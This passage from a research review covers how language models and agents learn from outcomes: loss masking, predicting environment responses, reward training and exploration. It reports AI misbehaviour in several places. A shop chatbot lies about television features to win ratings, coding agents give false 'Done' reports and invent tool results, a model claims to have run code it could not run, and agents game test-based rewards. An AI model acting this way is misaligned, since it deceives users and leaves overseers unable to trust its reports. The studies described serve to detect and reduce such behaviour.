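A model's past actions can also count as evidence of its own incompetence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then put wrong totals into the models' earlier replies. They judged each new reply by whether the model had added the latest number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. The models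 still got the next step wrong more often when the history contained more mistakes.

This is reasonable for a text predictor, because a writer who has made many mistakes will probably make more. But it causes errors in arithmetic, and using larger models didn't solve the problem. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. But these versions also no longer had access to their earlier reasoning, and removing the history helped ordinary models too.

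*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested 22 models by inserting a yes or no answer to one question, as if the model had given it, and then asking a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be "Is chess a sport?" and the second might be whether chess is physically demanding. Changing the inserted answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, which was one of the smallest.

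Post-training often changed the direction of this influence but didn't remove it. Armstrong artificially strengthened the models' internal signal for having answered "yes". This made "no" more likely on 0% to 21% of the next questions in three base models, and on 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. If the tuned models were discounting the earlier answer, it would have almost no effect on the next one, rather than pushing it the other way.

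None of these experiments gave a language model the prize-or-frog problem, in which the correct probability is known exactly. They show that many models give undue weight to their own earlier words, though the cause may differ between experiments. The results for Qwen3 suggest that some kinds of post-training can prevent at least one form of this error.

### Predictors that gain nothing from their effects

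The training gradient shows why a model gains nothing in pretraining from considering what its predictions might cause. Let D(x) be the probability of text x in the training data and p(x) the probability that the model gives it. The loss is −Σ D(x) log p(x). If changing the model's weights could change both p and D, the gradient of the loss would be

−Σ D(x) ∇log p(x) − Σ log p(x) ∇D(x)

The first sum improves the model's predictions of the data, while the second would change the data to make them easier to predict. When the training set is fixed, ∇D(x) is zero, so the second sum disappears.

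Suppose a system publishes forecasts of a bank run. If it publishes a 20% chance, customers stay calm and the chance really is 20%. If it publishes 99%, so many customers withdraw their money that the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Training the system on the scores of its published forecasts would therefore push it towards causing the run. Training it on records of past banks would not, because its forecasts cannot change what happened to them.

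Some alignment researchers see this as a safety advantage. A system trained to achieve results might learn to do so by deceiving or manipulating people. A predictor trained on fixed data gets no reward for influencing anyone, so people could ask it what is likely to happen and make the decisions themselves. Douglas and colleagues go further and briefly suggest limiting what some powerful models can do by deliberately keeping them mistaken about what they can control, though they don't test the idea.

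A model can still write harmful text even if its training never rewarded the text's effects. For example, if it predicts what a skilled fraudster would write next, it may produce a persuasive letter that can deceive a reader, because the fraudster it imitates would choose words for their effect.

The missing term in the gradient also doesn't guarantee how the model will behave after training. Training on fixed data doesn't reward a network for trying to influence the world, but it doesn't penalise one that would try only in deployment, as long as its predictions on the training text match those of a network that wouldn't. Similarly, when the clinic notes ended at the prescription, the loss was the same in two worlds with different cure rates.

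In practice, the training data also change, because people publish what models write and developers train later models on it. Within each round of training, the gradient still doesn't account for how the model might affect future data. But developers may keep the models whose published forecasts score best, and those scores can depend on what the forecasts caused. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text, without separating its actions from other people's, would also reinforce its delusions.

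The hardest objection to answer is that people want models that can act. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts rewards it for the results of its outputs, so the argument about fixed data no longer applies. Training the padlock model on its own attempts also corrected most of its delusion, so developers who want reliable agents have a good reason to give up the indifference to outcomes that makes a pure predictor seem safe.

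## Training on rewards and on environment responses

The record of an agent's attempt at a task contains information about results in the environment's response to each action, such as an error message or a list of files, and sometimes in a final score for the whole attempt. Developers can train on both the responses and the score, but the usual methods use the responses only as input to the model.

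### The loss mask

Developers often begin by fine-tuning a model on transcripts of other agents at work. In one transcript, an agent might run a program's tests and get the reply "2 failed", then edit a file, rerun the tests and get "all passed". In pretraining, the model would learn to predict all of this text, but fine-tuning normally uses a loss mask to exclude the terminal's replies from the tokens the model learns to predict.

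*Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes training on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, but summed only over the assistant's tokens. The tool outputs stay in the context, so the model learns to predict an edit with an earlier output such as "2 failed" in its context. But the loss doesn't depend on the probability that the model gives to "2 failed" itself.

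The usual reason for masking tool outputs is that a model trained to predict them might make them up. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a web agent trained this way could invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool and reading the real answer. The training loss would still fall smoothly, so nothing would alert the developer. *AgentMath* (2025) argues more narrowly that a model does not need to memorise results that a code interpreter can compute.

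*FaithEyes* (2026) describes a mask that goes further by leaving out wrong tool calls in training examples where a right call follows, so that the model doesn't learn to make a mistake on purpose before correcting it. Here, the developers used the result of an action to decide whether the model should imitate it.

One method has a model attempt each task several times, then fine-tunes it only on the full transcripts of successful attempts. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), this raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, from 13.0% to 34.4%. Reinforcement learning on task success, which also uses failed attempts and keeps generating new ones, raised it to 81.0%.

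The risk of invented tool outputs depends partly on the surrounding software. Normally the software stops the model after it writes a tool call, runs the tool and inserts the real output, so a deployed agent never has to write the output itself. Several research teams have therefore tried removing the mask.

### Predicting the terminal's replies

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) added the terminal's replies to the loss during reinforcement learning. They built on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. Training then makes the agent's tokens more likely in attempts that did better than average, and less likely in the others. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero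 and GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. This happens a lot on hard tasks, and their smaller model often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its attempts.

A failed attempt still shows what the terminal printed after each command. ECHO therefore uses the combined loss

L = L(GRPO, on the agent's tokens) + 0.05 × L(cross-entropy, on the terminal's tokens)

This adds almost no computation, because the model already processes the terminal's tokens as context. The researchers trained each model for 500 steps on 8,770 terminal tasks, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. They then measured success on 100 similar tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder public benchmark.

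| Starting model | Similar tasks, reward only | Similar tasks, ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, reward only | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuned on demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

The doubling on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rests on small numbers. In five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the first model succeeded 23 times with ECHO instead of 12, and the third succeeded 48 times instead of 23. ECHO added one success for the model that had learned from demonstrations. The gains on the similar tasks are more consistent, and ECHO without demonstrations did as well there as reward training that started from about 15,000 demonstrations.

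Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the terminal's replies to a larger model's commands. For Qwen3-8B, ECHO lowered the loss per terminal token from 0.29 to 0.07 on the similar tasks, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on a less familiar set. Training on reward alone barely changed this loss, although it raised the success rate on the similar tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. So a model can learn which commands earn a reward without getting noticeably better at predicting how the terminal will reply.

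The weight on the prediction loss has to stay small. At four times the chosen weight, some runs collapsed into issuing useless commands whose outputs were easy to predict. This likely happened because both objectives change the same network. The prediction loss takes the commands as given, so it doesn't directly reward choosing predictable ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers took their best 8B model, switched off the reward and trained it only to predict the terminal's replies to its own commands. Its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks, after they discarded attempts with malformed commands. On a third set it fell by 3.9 points. They suggest that Python's error messages often show what needs changing, while the tasks in the third set depend on files and settings that the terminal rarely displays. For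 each set, they reported the best result reached during training, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The model had no information about which attempts succeeded, so any improvement had to come indirectly from learning what its commands did.

### Removing the mask before reinforcement learning

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal transcripts, in which about 45% of the tokens were observations. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's tokens, and the other (ActObs) learned to predict the observations too. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, with no loss on observations.

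Right after fine-tuning, the versions performed about equally well with four billion parameters, and ActObs was slightly worse with eight billion. Reinforcement learning changed the comparison. The table gives the chance of solving a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

| After reinforcement learning | One attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, agent's tokens only | 5.6% | 18.0% |
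| 4 billion parameters, ActObs | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, agent's tokens only | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, ActObs | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The larger ActObs model was less reliable on a single attempt but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for the other version. Its commands varied more in their later parts, such as file paths and option settings. It solved one task by changing a virtual machine's settings one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked. Making the other version's choices equally random did not close the gap. On code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training, the smaller ActObs model succeeded in 13.9% of single attempts and its counterpart in 9.7%. The published margins of error account for variation between attempts by the same trained model, but not between training runs, which can differ a lot.

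Fine-tuning with the ordinary mask, which trains only on the agent's tokens, left the models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before any fine-tuning. Early on, the gradients for action tokens and terminal-output tokens pointed in similar directions, so learning to predict actions also helped the models predict terminal output. Within 10 to 20 steps, the gradients had become almost perpendicular, and further training on actions no longer helped. A model can therefore lose what it has learned from test logs about the effects of commands while it learns to write commands like an expert's.

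### When predicting observations hurts

Learning only to predict observations can damage an agent. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* describes fine-tuning the same seven-billion-parameter model to write the next observation, with no training on actions. Its success rate on ALFWorld dropped from 13.0% to 2.8%. Later reinforcement learning raised it to 80.4%, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. The mask's defenders are right about this risk, but ActObs avoided most of the harm by training on actions at the same time.

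Combined training doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues' larger model with ordinary fine-tuning solved 9.6% of tasks in one attempt when they used ECHO in the reinforcement learning stage and 12.3% when they didn't, although ECHO improved its results over 16 attempts. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the same loss on agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. On questions that combine several facts, it lowered the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 18.9% to 17.7% but raised that of an eight-billion-parameter model from 35.8% to 38.2%.

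Ran and colleagues think some of the smaller model's training was wasted on predicting irrelevant text. A search for someone's birthplace may return three articles that contain only one useful sentence. They therefore trained the model to predict only the sentences that made its own next response more likely, and gave less weight to text it could already predict. Accuracy rose to 22.1% for the smaller model and 40.5% for the larger one. But a misleading sentence can also make the next response more likely if that response is a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their score measures correlation and doesn't establish that a sentence improved the decision.

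Some observations also contain details that nobody could predict, such as random product codes. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on these tokens. If the model gives the true token probability p, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token with a 1% probability. The researchers replaced the loss −log p with 1 − p, which reduces the gradient to p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the same token. They also stopped training on tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. Adding this loss to GRPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on a simulated shopping site.

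However, this change makes the model's probabilities less accurate. Like the Brier score without its squaring, the new loss favours exaggerated probabilities. If a test passes 70% of the time, training pushes the model's probability for "passed" towards 100% until it reaches the confidence limit, beyond which training on "passed" stops. That may help an agent that only has to choose its next action, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how often the test fails.

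### True, mismatched and random targets

When an agent improves after learning to predict observations, the cause may be better prediction or some other change in behaviour from the extra training. To separate these effects, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with different rewards. Each copy read a situation and an action, reasoned about them and predicted the next observation. The first copy's reward depended on how closely its prediction matched the true observation, the second's on how closely it matched a real observation from some other moment, and the third's on a coin flip. None of this training rewarded success at the game.

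Afterwards, the researchers had each copy play ALFWorld, with a list of the permitted actions at every step.

| Training | Correct predictions | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction than before, yet tripled its success rate. Training on true observations raised the success rate by less than three more percentage points on single attempts and by almost nothing over 64. Without the list of permitted actions, the copy trained on true observations did worst of the three, solving 53% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 74% for the copy trained on coin flips. Results from a second text game, about science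 experiments, showed a similar separation between prediction and success, although success rates were very low.

All three copies compared more possible actions before choosing and got stuck in loops less often than the untrained model. The untrained model spent 24.7% of its steps repeating itself, and the coin-flip copy spent 1.9%. In one game, the copy trained on mismatched observations predicted that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway. The apple got hot, and the agent finished the task.

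These results make it hard to credit a higher success rate to better knowledge of the environment without a control of this kind, but they don't show that such knowledge is useless. The starting model was so prone to loops and invalid actions that almost any further training could have helped, and a stronger agent would gain less in this way. Che and colleagues also trained prediction separately, while ECHO trains it together with rewards for success. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* found that rewards for accurate predictions, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, reached 87.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for reinforcement learning alone. Repeating the experiment with mismatched predictions in the first stage would show how much of that difference depends on the predictions being accurate.

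### Ratings given before the results

Human ratings are another source of rewards, and people usually give them right after reading an answer. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. The rater has to guess what will happen, and the advice itself influences that guess.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot can see features of three televisions that the customer can't. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set was $800 gives 0.8. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and rated the chatbots, which were smaller Llama models.

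When customers gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, training steadily raised the ratings while true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot claimed that two of them did. The customer was pleased and gave a high rating, but ended up with a utility of −1. An honest answer would have led to no purchase and a utility of 0.

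To address this, the researchers delayed the rating until the customer had decided what to buy and a language model had simulated what happened next. Ratings and true utility then rose together. In the 8K television example, the chatbot now said that none of the televisions qualified. In a study with human participants, the method also improved both their results and their satisfaction. Although both chatbots had trained only on shopping, the one trained on delayed ratings became more truthful on a benchmark about popular misconceptions, while the one trained on immediate ratings became less truthful.

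The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A false claim about a television's resolution makes the customer expect a better television before the purchase, but it can't change the one that the simulator delivers. Liang and colleagues show that the method removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the rater's expectations, even when the simulator is a language model that makes mistakes.

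But those mistakes still affect what the chatbot learns. The shop has a table of product features that determines whether a purchase was suitable, but most advice can't be checked against such a table. Suppose a simulator had learned from clinic notes that drug A works better when B does. Raters would see simulated patients recover on A, and training would favour recommending A. Simulated hindsight can't supply a cure rate that nobody has measured, though it can keep training from rewarding a model for misleading people.

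### A puzzle with a known right answer

Rewards based on checked success do not depend on a rater's guess. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from such rewards in a game simple enough for them to calculate the correct beliefs and the best choices exactly.

The player has to get past obstacles, such as a locked chest, using one of two tools. A key normally opens the chest 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, perhaps a hammer, always does. A failed key therefore leaves the player unsure whether to try again or switch. If a share ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is

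π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

because an ordinary lock resists the key k times in a row with probability 0.2ᵏ. For ν = 5%, this gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

If the player has one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The player should therefore try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two.

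The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that calculated these probabilities but didn't always make the best choice. It switched with probability π(k), so after two failures it picked up the hammer 57% of the time. After likelihood training, the models reproduced this mix of choices almost perfectly. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise.

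| When 5% of locks have changed | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief that the lock has changed | 21% | 57% |
| Model chooses the hammer, before reinforcement learning | 22% | 56% |
| Model chooses the hammer, after reinforcement learning | 10% | 77% |
| Hammer wins on the last attempt | 21% | 57% |
| Key wins on the last attempt | 63% | 35% |

Training on rewards moved the model's choices towards the better option in both columns, even though most winning games use the key, which could have made the model persist with the key more often. On a last attempt after two failures, a player that hedges like the scripted one wins 47% of the time, while one that always switches wins 57%. Likelihood training does not push the model to close this gap, because it trains the model to predict the hedging. Reinforcement learning closed between 74% and 95% of the difference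 in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities no longer matched the correct beliefs. Before it, the model's 56% could have been read as a good estimate of the chance that the lock had changed. Read the same way afterwards, its probabilities would be 77% after two failures, when the correct figure is 57%, and 10% after one failure, when the correct figure is 21%. Reaching the best policy would move them to 100% and 0%. The reward depends on which tool the model uses, so accurate beliefs increase it only if they lead to a better choice. Developers who also want accurate probabilities need to reward them separately.

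### When the right action is rare

A model can't earn a reward for an action it never takes. To test how much this matters, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted player's games with games by a player who stopped using the key only after it had failed four times, which was too late to help. This made the right switch rare in the training data without changing the rules of the game.

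When the switch appeared in the data in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs learned it, provided the model made its attempts in groups of 4 or 16. When it appeared in at most one of every 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget of 102,400 attempts. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the switch's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the key still won most games.

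The researchers tested nine pairs of obstacles and tools. Near the boundary, the model tended to learn to switch tools for all nine pairs (53 of 210 runs) or for none (138 runs). In the successful runs, it seems to have learned a general rule to try the other tool after repeated failures. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

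The expected number of successful groups predicts fairly well, before a run starts, whether the model will learn the switch. A group of attempts at a problem is successful if at least one attempt switches at the right time and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups. The model learns the switch in one run in ten when this number is about 10, in half of runs when it is about 35, and in nine runs in ten when it is about 80.

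Larger groups did worse on the same number of attempts because they covered fewer problems. With 256 attempts per group, the standard budget covers only 400 problems. About 5% of those have changed locks, so the hammer can win in only about 20 groups, however often the model tries it. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned the switch, but all 10 learned it when the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned, almost exactly as predicted from the number of groups. Splitting one long run into eight short ones cut the number of successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, because each restart discarded the practice already done.

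The figure of 35 is specific to this game. The count remained the best predictor when the researchers changed the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, but some changes doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model didn't play well enough to test. Miłosz and colleagues' chess network did show a similar limit on puzzles where it initially assigned too little probability to the winning move.

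Pretraining therefore affects what a model can later learn from rewards. If one clinician in ten prescribes the better drug, a model trained to imitate clinicians will try it often enough for rewards to make it the usual choice. If only one in 10,000 does, the same reward training may make the model stop prescribing the drug, even though every patient who took it did well. The model could still learn to prefer the better drug through reinforcement learning if it treated many more patients or had some other reason to try it.

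### What the reward covers

A reward for a whole attempt contains little information about the individual decisions in it. In GRPO, every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. An agent that makes 19 sound decisions and one disastrous one will usually fail, and training then makes all 20 less likely. Sound decisions turn up more often in successes, so these errors tend to cancel, but only over many attempts. Verma describes a more direct method for web agents, which requires a program that can check single steps. The method compares two actions taken from the same page, one that the program approved and one that it rejected.

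Training on rewards also favours only the results that the checker measures. Suppose a coding agent can respond to bug reports with narrow or broad patches. Narrow patches pass the tests 95% of the time but fix the underlying fault only 60% of the time, while broad patches pass 80% of the time and fix the fault 75% of the time. A reward for passing the tests favours narrow patches by 15 percentage points, although broad patches fix the fault more often by the same margin. With enough training, the agent would write almost only narrow patches, and its training score would rise while it fixed fewer faults.

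Verma gives the example of a browser agent that earns its reward when a form goes through. The agent will learn to submit forms whether or not it has filled them in as the user asked. A better checker would also test the values in the fields and the final state of the site. In a test environment, developers can often write such a checker because they set up the task and know how it should end.

Delayed outcomes are harder to account for. The checker in ECHO's training ran its tests as soon as the agent finished, for at most two minutes, while Xia and Miller followed merged code for up to 180 days. An agent trained on the checker's results gets the same reward for code that passes the tests and keeps working as for code that passes but breaks months later.

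## Deployment without outcome feedback

When a deployed model's weights are fixed, information about how a decision turned out can reach it only through its context. How much of that information gets there depends on the software and people around the model.

| What comes back | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A chatbot recommends a treatment and the user closes the window | Nothing |
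| Observations that leave the outcome open | A coding agent sees its tests pass, but the fault appears only under real traffic | The rest of the session |
| The outcome, in the context | An agent shows an advertisement, sees whether the visitor clicked, and chooses the next one | Later choices in the same session |
| The outcome or a substitute for it, after the session | A programmer keeps or deletes the agent's code, and the developer trains on that | The weights or a stored memory, and so later sessions |

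The same decision could fall into any of these rows. In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o received no information about outcomes. The research assistants could have put outcomes in its context by pasting the results of their phone calls into later sessions, and OpenAI could have changed its weights by training on those results.

### Revising an answer without feedback

A model that gets no outcome feedback can still review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

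Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these researchers had used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. When stopped this way, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Most of this gain requires no skill at self-criticism. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half its mistakes within two more attempts, raising its accuracy to 87.9%.

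More recent results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The net effect follows from a simple formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points. It had started at 89.3%, so it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. With the same two rates, a model that started at 70% would have gained 6.7 points, and one that started at about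 87% would have broken even. A more accurate model therefore needs a higher recovery rate or a lower harm rate to avoid losing accuracy when it revises.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time, and 86.0% when the classifier decided. But on causal inference, one coding model stayed at 56.1% because its classifier never chose revision, which would have raised accuracy to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. Zhang trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, so they had outcome information the models lacked.

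Rereading an answer helps most when the model can check it against the question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a logic puzzle in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. A solution may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on this puzzle and almost never made a right answer wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on the puzzle, but only from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended questions in a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems.

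The formula in the puzzle contains everything needed to judge the answer, but a clinic note doesn't record whether the patient recovered. Rereading a prescription could reveal that the dose is too high for the patient's weight, but not whether the drug works.

Telling a model only whether its answer was right or wrong may not help much either. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that when a chemistry model was told its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If it had been told this only about wrong answers, it would have had no correct ones to give up, but it would presumably still have fixed very few mistakes.

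### Reporting work that never happened

Agents usually get observations, but these can all look good while the task remains unfinished. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed the branch to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy, so the work never reached the pull request. Another agent updated a form, saw the build succeed and reported that all the changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes. In that study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved.

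In other cases, the observations did reveal the failure. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes Gemini 3.1 Pro running out of queries while trying to clean up an email account. The model deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX got login errors while handling a product return and invented tool outputs and return numbers.

A model can also claim to have taken actions for which it has no tools. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that couldn't run code. The model repeatedly claimed to have run Python programs and, in one conversation, to have used a MacBook Pro outside the chat.

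It is hard to tell how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agent failures and found that the agent had misstated what it did in 679 of them (10.3%). One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which 22.58% of misalignment episodes were inaccurate self-reports. Both percentages are shares of known problems, so neither gives the chance that a given report is false. Anthropic and OpenAI now check their own models for false reports. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents without verifying them.

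Patterns in human text may explain some of this. People who write "I ran the tests" have usually run them, and people tend to write the closing message on a task after finishing it. After a request and a long record of edits, "Done, all tests pass" could therefore be a likely continuation whether or not the tests ran. That claim may then lead the model to continue as though the work were sound. This hypothesis fits the laptop example, since someone who reports a calculation has usually had a computer, but it fits less well with an agent that has just read an error message.

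The way agents are scored in tests and training may also lead them to invent tool results. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that benchmarks for tool use mostly score the final answer. An invented tool result and an honest report that the tool failed therefore get the same score when both lead to a wrong answer. If invented results happened to be right 5% of the time, an agent that invents them would score an average of 0.05 on tasks where its tool fails, while an honest agent would score 0. Reinforcement learning on that score would favour invention. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations, because only this one predicts that the training makes false reports more common.

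### Choosing among unknown payoffs

When outcomes do reach the context, the agent has to use them and may also have to decide which ones to seek. The multi-armed bandit is the standard problem for studying this. An agent faces several options, called arms after the lever on a slot machine, and doesn't know how much reward each one tends to give. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Trying a new arm may bring a lower reward now but could reveal a better option. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of what it would have received by always choosing the best arm.

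In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested language models on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. A greedy player presses each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first press 87% of the time. When both happen, the greedy player never presses the best button again, because its average is 0 and another button's average will always stay above 0. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, and the player can also get stuck in other ways.

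Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms avoid this by giving extra credit to arms that they have tried less. A standard version picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has chosen that arm. Suppose that after ten rounds button A has averaged 0.6 over eight presses and button B has averaged 0.5 over two. A scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and B scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the algorithm presses B.

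Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a plain prompt, behaved much like the greedy player. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it stopped choosing the best button after the early rounds. In 48% of shorter, 100-round runs, the greedy player never chose the best button in the second half, compared with 2% for UCB. Only one of the combinations of model and prompt that the researchers tried explored well. In that one, GPT-4 received a hint to explore and each button's average, calculated by other software, and reasoned in writing before choosing. Without the calculated averages, GPT-4 failed to explore well.

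In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues looked for the causes in three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played ten-armed bandits for 50 rounds. When they reasoned in writing, the smallest tried an average of 40% of the arms and the other two 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly settled within ten rounds on the best arm they had found.

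The smallest model also tended to copy actions from its history. When the researchers repeated one action many times in that history, the model chose it 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from supervised pretraining, since programs that learn by imitation in other settings also often repeat recent actions. In most text, something that has just been repeated many times is likely to come next.

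The researchers told the largest model to calculate the UCB scores and then act on them, but it often failed to follow its own calculations. Its written calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. When they did, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

Reinforcement learning on the results of the game reduced regret for the two smaller models. It also increased the share of arms the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points and made it copy less, though the model still explored less than UCB. Rewarding it during training for each new arm it tried raised that share from 50% to 70%. The most effective change was simply to have the software make the model try every arm once at the start, after which the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as UCB. That model could use the results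 reasonably well once it had them, but it had not tried enough arms on its own to get them.

Imitation also worked for the smallest model, which did about as well as a UCB algorithm after fine-tuning on 32,000 games the algorithm had played. A UCB algorithm bases its choices entirely on earlier results, all of which appear in the context. Its imitator therefore has all the information behind those choices, unlike a model imitating the expert who knew which box held the prize.

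### Exploration in newer models

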